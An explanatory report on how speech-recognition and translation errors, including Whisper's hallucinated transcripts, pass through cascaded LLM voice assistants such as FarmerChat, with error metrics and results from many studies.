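# How speech recognition and machine translation errors spread through conversational AI

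## What happens between a spoken question and the spoken answer?

A voice assistant answers spoken questions aloud. Familiar ones set timers and play music. Newer ones answer open questions about subjects such as farming or health, often over an ordinary phone line, using a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text in reply to text. Because the LLM works on text, and often works best in English, developers combine it with other software. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the recorded speech into a written transcript, machine translation (MT) converts text from one language into another, and speech synthesis reads the final text aloud. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade because each stage works on the output of the one before.

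### One question, stage by stage

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services that teams in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar built between 2023 and 2025. It follows an imagined call through the design they share. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rains, phones the service and asks in Swahili when she should plant.

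The user's phone records the question. Many services then run a small model that finds where speech starts and stops and cuts out the silence, so the recogniser has less audio to process. If this model cuts off a quiet first word, no later stage can restore it. The system also needs to know the language, which often determines which recogniser gets the audio. Some services ask the user to choose it. Callers to Darli AI, a farm advice line from Farmerline, do this before they speak, according to GSMA's *Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI*. Other services run a classifier that guesses the language from the sound.

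Next, the recogniser assigns probabilities to pieces of text given the sound. It keeps several candidate transcripts as it works through the recording and normally returns only the most probable one. In the inbound translation step, a translation model then turns that transcript into an English question, such as "when is the best time to plant my beans?" The model is typically a cloud service that the developer pays for by the request.

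Software then classifies the English question as one about beans that calls for a weather forecast, and fetches the forecast from an outside provider. Most of the services also search a collection of farming manuals and guidelines, from dozens to more than a hundred sources, and give the LLM the relevant passages along with the question (retrieval-augmented generation). The LLM writes an English answer, which has to be short and simply worded because the farmer will hear it over the phone. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili (the outbound translation), and a synthesiser turns the Swahili into speech. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she stops talking.

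What crosses from one stage to the next is nearly always a single piece of text or audio, and a good deal stays behind.

| Handover | What crosses | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Phone to speech detector | A recording | Whatever the speaker is pointing at or looking at |
| Speech detector to recogniser | The audio classed as speech, plus a language label | Pauses, any speech the detector missed, doubt about the language |
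| Recogniser to translator | One string of text | Tone, emphasis, who spoke, the other likely transcripts, the confidence score |
| Translator to search and LLM | One English string | The original wording, other possible translations |
| LLM to translator | One English answer | The passages behind it, other answers of similar probability |
| Translator to synthesiser | One string in the user's language | The English answer |
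| Synthesiser to user | Sound | On a plain phone line, any text to reread |

The software briefly holds much of the information listed in the right-hand column. The recogniser computes alternative transcripts that it ranks lower, and some suppliers return a confidence score on request, but the next stage has no input for either.

FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is a large working example. Sharma reports 15 languages, five countries and more than 10 million questions in *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) describe its voice processing as of September 2026 in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*. One recogniser transcribes the recording, the recogniser's supplier accepts or rejects the clip based on length and noise, and the software then treats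 the transcript as if the farmer had typed it. The model that writes the answer receives a label showing whether the question arrived as text, voice or image, but no indication of how good the transcript is.

The answering stage can itself have more than one step. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that Digital Green tested for FarmerChat. One model produces short statements in the style of verified facts, such as a dose or a date, and a second step rewrites them as friendly conversation. The facts are therefore reworded one more time before they reach the farmer.

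Only a few developers so far give the language model more than a translation of the user's question. In *ASHABot*, a chatbot for Indian community health workers, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave the model both the Hindi question and its English translation.

Collis and colleagues describe a case that shows why it matters that the recogniser passes on only its first choice. A Hindi-speaking farmer says "mushroom" with a local pronunciation, something like *mushraum*. The recogniser writes the similar-sounding *machchharon*, which the translator correctly renders as "mosquitoes". The system then searches for mosquitoes, and the farmer gets an answer unrelated to the crop. Only the recogniser made a mistake, but every later stage used its wrong word. If the recogniser had also passed on its second choice, a later stage might have been able to compare the two.

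### Why English sits in the middle

Language models learn largely from text on the web, where English is the dominant language. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) puts English at 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify. Developers therefore expect better answers in English. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant that combines farmers' questions with readings from sensors in their fields. The assistant first converts every non-English message, typed or spoken, into English. Its developers justify this by citing earlier findings that multilingual models often reason more reliably in English.

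How much translation helps depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested how well two open models, Llama and Qwen, checked claims when given the correct evidence. Machine translation into English raised Llama's accuracy from 17.89% to 50.53% for Romanian and from 24.74% to 64.21% for Greek. Qwen gained far less, rising from 34.21% to 42.63% for Romanian and from 46.84% to 51.05% for Greek. Llama scored 80% on English material, so translation closed only about half of the gap between its Romanian and English results. Part of the remaining gap comes from the translation itself, which simplified the text and lost context.

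Translating a question into English also makes it easier to match against source documents. Collis and colleagues found that most good, current farming information was available only in English. But two of the partners in their project, Viamo and Sahaj, built a search system that could use Swahili material directly.

Translation software also tends to be better when English is one of the two languages. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation* (2026) compared language pairs on COMET, a score from a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Pairs without English scored substantially lower, and their scores varied more. A developer who used Hindi instead of English as the intermediate language in a Swahili service would probably start with a worse translation. For languages with too little written text to adapt a model, translating into English and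 out again may be the only option at present. *BYOL* (2026), a method for adding languages to existing models, falls back on this approach in those cases.

The argument from model quality is getting weaker, at least for the best models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares each model's scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam available in 42 languages, with its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the small Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. The exam uses clean written text, so these figures probably overstate how well the models would handle a farmer's phone call. The gap between the two models matters more, because advice services often run small models to save money. FarmerChat uses fine-tuned versions of models such as GPT-4o Mini for that reason, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future*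 (2026).

Translation is improving too. On *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, average scores for translating languages with little training text rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Because both routes are improving, comparisons between them quickly go out of date.

### Why the parts come from different suppliers

A developer might buy the stages from different companies mainly because no company is good at every language. Digital Green tested ten recognisers on farmers' recordings in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, and Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues report that a system that leads in one of the three can perform very badly in another. Digital Green's FarmerChat therefore sends audio to Google, Navana Tech or Sarvam AI, depending on the country and language. An earlier version, described in O'Reilly's *Generative AI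 for Farming*, combined Google Translate, Azure, Whisper and Bhashini.

Developers also want to be able to replace parts of a system when prices change, a better Swahili recogniser comes out, or a government asks for hosting inside the country. The EkStep Foundation promotes VoicERA, an open-source set of voice components, on the ground that it works with several telephone providers, speech engines and language models, with no lock-in to any of them. According to Digital India's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, VoicERA runs on BHASHINI, the Indian government's language platform, which itself offers speech recognition, translation and synthesis.

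Developers can replace one supplier's component with another's in an afternoon because every supplier accepts and returns plain text. Confidence scores and lists of alternatives come in different formats, if suppliers provide them at all. Passing only plain text avoids this incompatibility but discards information about how uncertain each component was.

Even when a recogniser produces plain text, that text may not suit the translation model. Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, has no standard spelling, and writers mark some of its vowels with either a tilde or a bar. Collis and colleagues report that a recogniser trained on 76 hours of checked recordings was the best available for Gikuyu at the time, but that combining it with translation software gave much worse results. They suspect the accent marks were the cause. A native speaker can sort out the marks, but recognisers wrote them in different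 ways, and the translation models gave substantially different translations depending on which mark appeared.

Spoken answers are also delayed because each question needs at least four model calls, and the services struggled to respond reliably in under five seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, by hosting models in the country and sending smaller audio files. Reducing delay is also one reason for direct-audio models, which process the sound without transcribing it first.

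### How developers measure each stage

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). Someone writes down what the speaker actually said, software lines the transcript up against that reference, and the errors go into a formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S counts the words the recogniser replaced (substitutions), D the words it left out (deletions), I the words it added (insertions), and N the words in the reference. Suppose the farmer asks "when is the best time to plant my beans" and the transcript reads "when is best time to plan my beans now". The transcript omits "the", replaces "plant" with "plan", and adds "now". Three errors in a nine-word reference give a WER of 33%. Because insertions count as errors, a transcript with many added words can have a WER above 100%.

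If the transcript instead reads "when is the best time to plant my greens", it has only one error, for a WER of 11%, but it is more damaging than the first. A reader could easily guess what the first transcript meant, while this one is a sensible question about a different crop. WER weights every error equally, so a low average can hide the loss of the one word that mattered.

The error rate depends on how researchers prepare the texts and combine the results. Most first put the two texts being compared into a common form, so that "20" and "twenty" do not count as a mismatch, and different rules for doing so give different rates. Researchers can then either average the rates for each recording or pool the errors, dividing total errors by total words. If a two-word clip has both words wrong and an 18-word clip has none wrong, averaging the two rates gives 50%, while pooling gives two errors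 in 20 words, or 10%. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues pool the errors.

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters instead of words. Transcribing "plant" as "plan" in a nine-word sentence of 39 characters, including spaces, gives a CER of under 3% but a WER of about 11%. This makes CER fairer for languages with long compound words or unsettled spelling.

The two common scores for translation compare the output with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. chrF does much the same with short sequences of characters, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less. Both can give a good translation a low score if its wording differs from the reference. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026)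 found that language models preserved the meaning of medical texts as faithfully in languages with little training text as in others, although their BLEU scores were lower in those languages.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against written criteria. For the Gikuyu test, the scale ran from 0 for nonsense to 1 for perfect meaning and grammar, with 0.4 for some meaning preserved. Collis and colleagues also compared a judge with human agronomists on answers to farming questions. The judge's marks were close to the agronomists', at times slightly lower. It was the best of the automatic measures, and the only one to reach even low-to-medium correlation with the human marks on more than one criterion, but that is too weak to reliably tell two similar systems apart.

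Each of these scores usually describes one stage, so a service can have respectable WER and BLEU scores and still answer a mushroom grower's question with information about mosquitoes. The person on the phone needs both the question and the answer to arrive with their meaning intact.

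## How does speech recognition change the question?

The most familiar recognition error is writing a word that sounds like the one spoken, as happened to the grower who asked about mushrooms and heard about mosquitoes. Recognisers also leave words out, write down what somebody else in the room said, make mistakes when a speaker switches language, and sometimes produce whole sentences that nobody spoke. Someone reading the transcript may spot a garbled word, but cannot see a missing one and has no reason to suspect a sensible sentence on the wrong subject.

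### Words that sound alike

Singh and colleagues went through farmers' recordings from FarmerChat and listed the farming words that recognisers most often replaced with something else. The seven most common confusions are all in Hindi.

| The farmer said | The transcript has | Count |
|---|---|---|
| *davā* (medicine or pesticide) | *dāvā* (claim) | 335 |
| *khād* (fertiliser) | *khādya* (food) | 194 |
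| *bīj* (seed) | *bīch* (in between) | 153 |
| *pattā* (leaf) | *patā* (address) | 144 |
| *ropne* (to transplant) | *rokne* (to stop) | 88 |
| *gehūn* (wheat) | *gem* (a non-word) | 81 |
| *mūng* (green gram) | *munh* (mouth) | 74 |

Six of the seven replacements are ordinary Hindi words, so the transcript still looks like something a person might say. General recognisers probably make these swaps because they learned mostly from read or broadcast speech, in which claims and addresses come up more often than pesticides and leaves. When the sound is ambiguous, the recogniser picks the word that is more likely in general. The counts show which confusions are common, but not how likely a recogniser is to mishear a particular farmer who says *davā*.

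*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) details Digital Green's earlier test of ten recognisers on 10,934 FarmerChat recordings. Overall, 34% of the errors were in words closely tied to farming, such as those for crops, pests, soil and timing, and 38% were in general vocabulary.

Some word swaps are harmless. One of the most frequent Hindi "errors" in the ten-recogniser test, with 124 cases, is *makka* turning into *makai*, and both words mean maize. Singh and colleagues had a language model sort 13,904 pairs of similar-sounding farming terms by meaning. It labelled 74% of the pairs as different in meaning and 16% as two spellings of one word, with the rest split between synonyms and unrelated words. Similarity in sound is therefore a poor guide to whether a swap is dangerous. Software that changed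 every near-match to the most common similar-sounding word would introduce errors of its own, such as turning "medicine" into "claims".

### Missing words and other people's voices

Recognisers sometimes keep only part of a word. Chandrashekar and colleagues list the Telugu *eeroju* (today) becoming *roju* (day) 34 times, and the Hindi *ekad* (acre) becoming *ek* (one) 11 times. The second error could matter a lot in a question about how much fertiliser to use per acre. When a recogniser drops a whole word, later stages have nothing to correct. For example, a question about treating leaf spots on tomatoes still makes sense without "tomatoes".

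Other people's speech is a larger problem. About one clip in five in FarmerChat's human-checked set has more than one speaker, and about 4% have three or more. Often a relative or an extension worker, whose job is to advise farmers, holds the phone and talks while the farmer is talking. In one Hindi clip, the helper asks the farmer what he is going to ask, and the farmer says that pests are attacking the mustard. A recogniser that returns a single transcript runs both speakers' words together without marking who said what.

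Singh and colleagues scored four current recognisers against the farmer's words alone, on 2,151 clips with one speaker and 522 with several. The error rate of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 34% to 83% when other people were talking. For the Indian supplier Sarvam it rose from 32% to 71%, for Microsoft's Azure from 37% to 69%, and for IndicConformer, a small model that can run on the device, from 33% to 51%. Part of this increase comes from recognisers correctly transcribing bystanders, since every such word counts as an insertion error. The systems that pick up the most background speech therefore score worst. The farmer's question may still be in the transcript, but the language model has to identify it. Digital Green has since built a processing stage that isolates the farmer's voice before transcription.

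Older tests may have understated how often recognisers transcribe bystanders, because some of their reference transcripts included bystanders' words too. In an audit of Digital Green's annotation sheet, 47 of 157 multi-speaker clips had a reference that included a bystander's words. A recogniser judged against such a reference scores better if it transcribes the bystander.

Farmers also mix languages within a question, but many recognisers are designed for one language per recording. Singh and colleagues note that recognisers sometimes transcribed Telugu or Odia speech in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. A translator set to Odia would then receive text in the wrong script.

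Whisper, a free speech recogniser from OpenAI, is popular where people mix languages because it handles switches between languages better than most recognisers. It still makes many more errors there than on clear speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested it on 4,694 clips of speech from Malaysia, where one sentence may switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 31.8%, compared with 3.5% on English audiobooks. Language mixing explains only some of that gap, since audiobook readers also speak clearly into good microphones.

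### How much of the meaning gets through

Error rates do not show whether a transcript preserves the meaning of a question. Singh and colleagues estimated this by having a language model compare one cloud recogniser's transcripts of farmers' questions with human transcripts and judge whether the intent was the same.

| Noise in the recording | Intent preserved | Partly preserved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
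| Low | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Medium | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| High | 78% | 12% | 10% |

Noise raises the share of lost questions from 6% to 10%. But even in the quietest recordings, about one question in six lost some or all of its meaning, so better microphones and noise removal would solve only a small part of the problem. Singh and colleagues note that these figures come from a language model's judgments, which people have yet to confirm.

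Chandrashekar and colleagues got worse results with a similar method. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how useful the transcripts from the best recogniser in each language would be for answering the farmer. It rated 37% of the Hindi transcripts, 27% of the Telugu and 50% of the Odia as either unusable or so wrong on a key term that the farmer would need different advice. Hindi did worse than Telugu even though its recogniser had a much lower WER, 16.2% against 33.2%. They suggest several explanations: Telugu questions are shorter, Telugu errors may fall on less important words, and GPT-4o may not grade the languages consistently. No agronomist checked the ratings.

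The two studies used different recognisers, clips and grading scales, so their results can differ widely without contradicting each other. Depending on the language and the judge, between a sixth and a half of spoken farming questions reached the next stage with their meaning damaged. Neither study supports the assumption, made by most of these services, that a transcript is as good as typed text.

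### No recogniser leads in every language

The ten-recogniser test also shows the size of the gaps that lead FarmerChat to use several suppliers. The table gives word error rates for five of the systems, calculated from their full transcripts, regardless of who was speaking.

| Recogniser | Hindi | Telugu | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Azure | 31.0% | 44.5% | 35.1% |
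| Sarvam AI | 28.7% | 46.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| Whisper | 46.8% | incoherent | 125.6% |

Google was the most accurate of the ten systems in Hindi and Telugu, but in Odia it made about seven errors for every ten words spoken. Azure made half as many errors as Google in Odia but nearly twice as many in Hindi. In Odia, Whisper made more errors than the number of words the farmers spoke. Gemini's error rates were high mainly because it transcribed everyone audible in the recording. When Chandrashekar and colleagues kept only the main speaker's words, its error rates fell to 18.5% in Hindi and about 38% in Telugu and Odia.

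Azure seems to have led in Odia because it was better at recognizing the language. Chandrashekar and colleagues credit its ability to separate speakers, but it scored 35.1% both with and without speaker selection, and it detected more than one speaker in only 2.2% of the Odia recordings.

A developer who chose Google for all of India because it did well in Hindi would therefore give Odia speakers a nearly useless service, and could not tell this from the Hindi results. It makes sense to test each language separately on recordings from the service's own users. Even within one language, the choice depends on how errors are weighted, since Google loses its lead in Hindi when mistakes on farming words count for more.

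Such rankings also go out of date. In the ten-recogniser test, a model from the Indian research group AI4Bharat came last in Hindi, with a WER of 59.8%. By September 2026 Singh and colleagues were testing a different AI4Bharat model, IndicConformer, which had the lowest error rate of their four systems on unprocessed Hindi audio, at 31.7%. The order of the languages has been more stable. Gemini 3.7 Flash, tested on the same kind of recordings, still had error rates of 39.5% in Hindi, 46.0% in Telugu and 54.0% in Odia.

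### Sentences that nobody spoke

Unlike the errors discussed so far, a speech recognition hallucination does not start from something a person said. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) distinguishes hallucinations, which are often fluent and coherent but unrelated to the spoken words in sound or meaning, from sound-alike errors, which resemble the spoken words. WER does not distinguish between them because it counts wrong words regardless of their source.

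Whisper is the best-studied case, and its design explains much of the behaviour. One part of the model turns the sound into numbers, and another, the decoder, writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and the text it has already written. The decoder is in effect a language model that also takes sound as input. When a recording contains no speech, the sound provides little information, so the decoder relies mainly on which text usually follows which. Zolkepli points out that the decoder can avoid writing text only by ending the transcript, and that this is what it does worst.

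The training data made this worse. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, explain that silence, music or noise in such data can be paired with arbitrary text, which teaches the model to associate those sounds with fluent sentences. Consistent with this, the invented text often consists of stock phrases from online video, such as "thank you for watching", its Malay equivalent, or the Russian for "to be continued". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the most common ones so that they can be filtered out.

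Whisper has its own filter, which uses the model's estimate of the probability that a segment contains no speech and the average log-probability of the text it wrote, a measure of its confidence. By default, the filter discards a segment only if the first number is above 0.6 and the second is below −1.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each piece of text. If a water pump hums for ten seconds and Whisper puts the chance of no speech at 90% but writes "thank you" with high confidence, the filter keeps the segment because only the first condition is met. Aparin and colleagues found that hallucinated text often meets neither condition, because the model is confident in its words and also puts the chance of no speech low.

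*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. In the spring of 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of American English interviews through Whisper. They found invented phrases or sentences in 1.4% of the transcripts, and 38% of those hallucinations contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or a false claim of authority. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a line about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and on a second run it added a different recipe step. The researchers found candidate hallucinations by looking for differences between runs, so they probably missed those that came out the same both times. By December 2023, an updated Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings that had previously produced hallucinations.

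That improvement did not carry over to recordings without speech. Three studies from 2026 measured how often Whisper large-v3 wrote text for audio whose correct transcript was blank. Zolkepli ran the model without its filter, as some widely used hosting software does. Aparin and colleagues applied the two thresholds described above. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, used OpenAI's version of the software with its default no-speech setting.

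| Study | Audio | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of other sounds | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 clips of city noise, background noise and sound effects | 86.9% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 800 clips of environmental sounds | 44.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 clips of city sounds | 76.1% |
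| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,621 sound effects without voices or music | 21.4% |

The rates depend on the method as well as the audio. Aparin and colleagues used the same model and the same 8,732 city sounds, but reported text output for more than 95% of them, compared with 76.1% in the table. The difference probably comes from how each team ran the software and its filter. Zolkepli's figures count only output that contains words. If a lone full stop also counts, Whisper wrote something on every clip in all three of Zolkepli's sets. The 21.4% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report exactly the same rate for Whisper's small model.

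All of these tests use recordings without speech, but people who phone an advice service usually speak. Zolkepli's search through 8,000 clips from each of several audio collections is a better guide to ordinary use. Zolkepli counted the clips on which Whisper either wrote words when no one was talking or got stuck repeating itself. The share was 54.7% for YouTube clips with heavy background noise, 2.9% for recordings of meetings, 0.4% for conference calls and 0.05% for parliamentary speeches. The share for farmers' calls is probably well below the YouTube figure, since the calls contain speech, and well above the parliamentary one.

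### Newer recognisers do it too

Koenecke and colleagues took 187 recordings on which OpenAI's Whisper had failed and ran them through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable cases and concluded in 2024 that hallucination was a problem specific to OpenAI. But because they chose the recordings for Whisper's failures, the test could not show whether the other services failed on other recordings.

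Later work has superseded that conclusion. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to mark hallucinations in transcripts that seven recognisers made of real company earnings calls. The recognisers were four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models, two called Canary and one called Parakeet. The annotators found hallucinations in 33.6% and 30.4% of the clips for the Canary models, 33.7% for Parakeet, and 21.4% to 43.8% for the Whisper versions. These rates don't represent everyday use, because Barański and colleagues selected the 3,611 clips from a much larger set as the ones the seven systems disagreed about most.

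Models built on more recent language technology are no less prone to producing text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and other noise, some with very faint speech underneath, that they expected to fool recognisers. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the clips that held no transcribable speech, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%.

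Some newer recognisers may write words on non-speech sounds partly because they were trained on Whisper's transcripts. Developers often filter the obvious hallucinations out of these transcripts first. Zolkepli argues that this removes the examples that would teach the new model to return nothing, so it learns only to transcribe speech as Whisper does. Adding noise clips with blank transcripts to the training data helps, but it can also make the model miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper trained this way wrote words on only 9.3% of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, against 69.8% for the original large-v3. A developer who chooses a recogniser because it rarely writes words on noise may get one that drops real words.

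Most hallucinated text is short and dull. In the earnings calls, each system's ten most common hallucinated phrases, such as "you", "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its hallucinations on average. A stray "thank you" at the end of a farmer's question would probably do no harm. Others can be more serious. GPT-4o mini, which Barański and colleagues used to grade severity, classed more than a quarter of each system's hallucinations as contradicting or changing the meaning. Some appeared in transcripts with a WER of only about 6%, which most developers would regard as excellent. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports that Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much" into an interview where a woman described the death of her mother. Four of the study's 16 conversations had at least one invented sentence.

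### Who gets the worse transcripts

Speech recognition is more likely to hallucinate when people pause a lot. Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, with speakers who had no speech impairment. Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap was slightly wider (1.8% against 1.1%) after matching speakers by age, gender, education and other traits. On average, 41% of each aphasia recording contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other group. Long silences and longer utterances were the strongest predictors of a hallucination, which suggests that the pauses matter more than the diagnosis. Koenecke and colleagues expect the same for very old people and people speaking a second language, but did not test either group. A farmer who stops to think halfway through a question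 may run a similar risk.

Accent affects the accuracy of even the best systems. Xu and colleagues tested recognisers on English read by Americans and Singaporeans. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 5.3% for the Americans and 8.7% for the Singaporeans. Seed-ASR, the most accurate of the established systems on this test, had a WER of 4.3% for the Americans and 6.5% for the Singaporeans, which is about 50% higher. When the same groups whispered, as someone might when asking about their health in a shared room, Whisper large-v3's WER rose to 8.2% for the Americans and 19.0% for the Singaporeans.

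The differences between languages are far larger. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 20 recordings in each of 58 languages and measured the character error rate. It was about 1% for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, 7.5% for the typical language, 144% for Somali, 158% for Khmer and 181% for Amharic. Twenty recordings per language give only a rough measure, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap that wide. Amharic is one of the four languages Digital Green plans to add to its voice work next.

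## How does translation change the question?

A translation system can mistranslate a correct question. It can also receive a question that already contains speech recognition errors and turn it into fluent English that shows no sign of them. Most tests of translation software use error-free text, so they measure only the first problem.

### Translating a correct question

The *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences that current systems translate badly. Contributors supply a sentence, a correct translation, and rules that any translation has to satisfy, such as using the right meaning of a word. A sentence qualifies only if at least eight of the ten models tried on it break a rule. The September 2026 version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. About 73% go from another language into English, the direction in which an assistant translates a user's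 question.

Many failures involve words with several meanings. For example, most models translate the "paper" that a researcher submits to a workshop as *Papier*, the German word for the material. Others involve unfamiliar words that look familiar. Given a Hausa sentence about torrential rain that contains the word *marka-marka*, Google Translate wrote "This monsoon is marked", and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote that the rain falls in patches. A farmer who asked how to protect a field from such rain could get advice meant for a dry spell.

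A translation system may mistake a name for a common word, as happened to the Indian health workers described below, or keep a name that it should drop. For example, a Greek expression for a disaster literally tells someone called Charalambos to cry, and one model's English version ended "It's all over, Charalampos".

Some words and word endings have no English equivalent. The Turkish suffix *-muş* can mark something the speaker did not witness, and English needs an extra word such as "apparently" to convey it. If the translator leaves that word out, a neighbour's rumour about a medicine reads like something the patient saw. Times and measures can also mislead even when the number is translated correctly. Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so *saa mbili*, literally "hour two", is eight o'clock. A translator that writes "two o'clock" moves a dose by six hours. Many Indian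 farmers measure land in *bigha*, a unit whose size varies by region, so a question about fertiliser per bigha stays ambiguous even in an accurate translation.

Translation can add information that the speaker did not give. Swahili uses the same forms for "he" and "she", so a translator working into English may give a sick child a sex that the parent never mentioned. Models can also get gender wrong when the context makes it clear. One English sentence in the benchmark says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for female nurses.

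Politeness matters less when translating the user's question into English than when translating the answer back. English has one "you", so the respectful forms of Hindi or Korean disappear, usually without harm to the question. Forms of address are riskier. Korean speakers often call an elderly stranger "grandmother", and most models translate this literally, which makes a customer sound like a relative. In a health question, that could wrongly suggest a family history.

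Models can mistranslate a negation when it is unclear which words it applies to. The benchmark includes an old Latin oracle to a soldier, in which "never" can apply to either "return" or "die in war". Most models attach it to "die", so their German translations say that he will come home. A speaker would make the meaning clear with a pause, which a transcript can show only as punctuation.

In many of these cases, the models can produce the right translation but do not detect that the sentence needs special care. On average, the models passed 7.3% of the examples unaided and 89.8% when Zouhar and colleagues put the contributor's rules in the prompt, though part of the increase is because some rules give the answer away. When the models first wrote their own rules, they passed only 13.0%. A developer who knows which words cause trouble in farming or maternal health may therefore improve translations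 more by listing those words for the translation model than by asking it to be careful.

### Translating a faulty transcript

The recogniser confused the farmer's word for mushrooms with the word for mosquitoes, and the translator only passed on the mistake. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace most errors of this kind to the step from sound to text in *When End-to-End is Overkill*. Two recordings that sound nearly the same can become very different texts.

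A translator that tries to repair its input can also damage correct text. In one of the benchmark's Czech examples, *frnk* imitates the sound of something whooshing away. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, turned it into the name Frank.

Spoken language has no full stops, so the recogniser has to guess where sentences end. The words "I was going to spray no rain is coming" could mean "I was going to spray. No rain is coming" or "I was going to spray. No, rain is coming". The English translation will look fine with either reading.

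The European Parliament's live translation system shows how much these breaks matter. The Parliament began the project in 2019 so that deaf and hard-of-hearing people could follow its debates, and by November 2022 the system covered 19 languages. *An experiment in error analysis of real-time speech machine translation* (Di Nuovo, 2023) reports a test of the system on short speeches by members. The word error rates were good, from about 3% to 11% depending on the language. But when four annotators marked errors by hand in six of the languages, the biggest problem in the transcripts was misplaced sentence breaks, which the word error rate does not count because it ignores punctuation.

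In one French speech, a member said that protecting citizens from online hate was a good use of the most advanced technologies. The speech recogniser put full stops after "hate" and "use" and changed *des* to *les*. The Italian translation kept the breaks, so "the most advanced technologies" became a separate sentence with no link to the rest.

The annotators' ranking of the languages also differed from the ranking by word error rate. Romanian had the lowest error rate of the five languages, at 2.8%, but by far the worst average marks. Spanish had the best marks, with an error rate of 4.9%. The sample was small, with three speeches per language, and the annotators disagreed about whether the Romanian transcripts had too many breaks or too few. They generally marked the translations less harshly than the transcripts. Di Nuovo suggests that the translator handled some recognition errors well,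 although a translation that reads better than its source may also have hidden an error.

*Assessing the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors on Machine Translation Quality* (Ruiz and Federico, 2014) separates the effects of different word errors. Ruiz and Federico ran eight recognisers' transcripts of 580 utterances from English TED talks through one English-to-French translator and compared the results with translations of perfect transcripts. They measured quality by the number of edits needed to correct each translation, divided by its length. Each additional percentage point of word error rate added about 0.63 points to this edit rate.

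The kind of error mattered too. Replacing a grammatical word, such as a preposition, added about 0.72 points per percentage point of such errors, while replacing a noun, verb or other content word added 0.61. Dropping a content word added 0.63, compared with 0.55 for a grammatical word. The translation system of that era assembled sentences from stored phrases, and a wrong preposition probably broke up the phrases around it. Neural models have since replaced such systems, so this ranking may no longer hold. The ranking also reflects the measure, which weights every error equally, as the word error rate does.

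Ruiz and Federico restored the punctuation from the correct transcript before translating, so their figures exclude errors in sentence breaks, which caused the most trouble in the Parliament. They also compare two utterances with the same word error rate of 20%. The translation edit rate was 46.7% for the five-word utterance and 28.4% for the 25-word one. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a single error may harm the translation of a short question over the phone more than that of a long speech.

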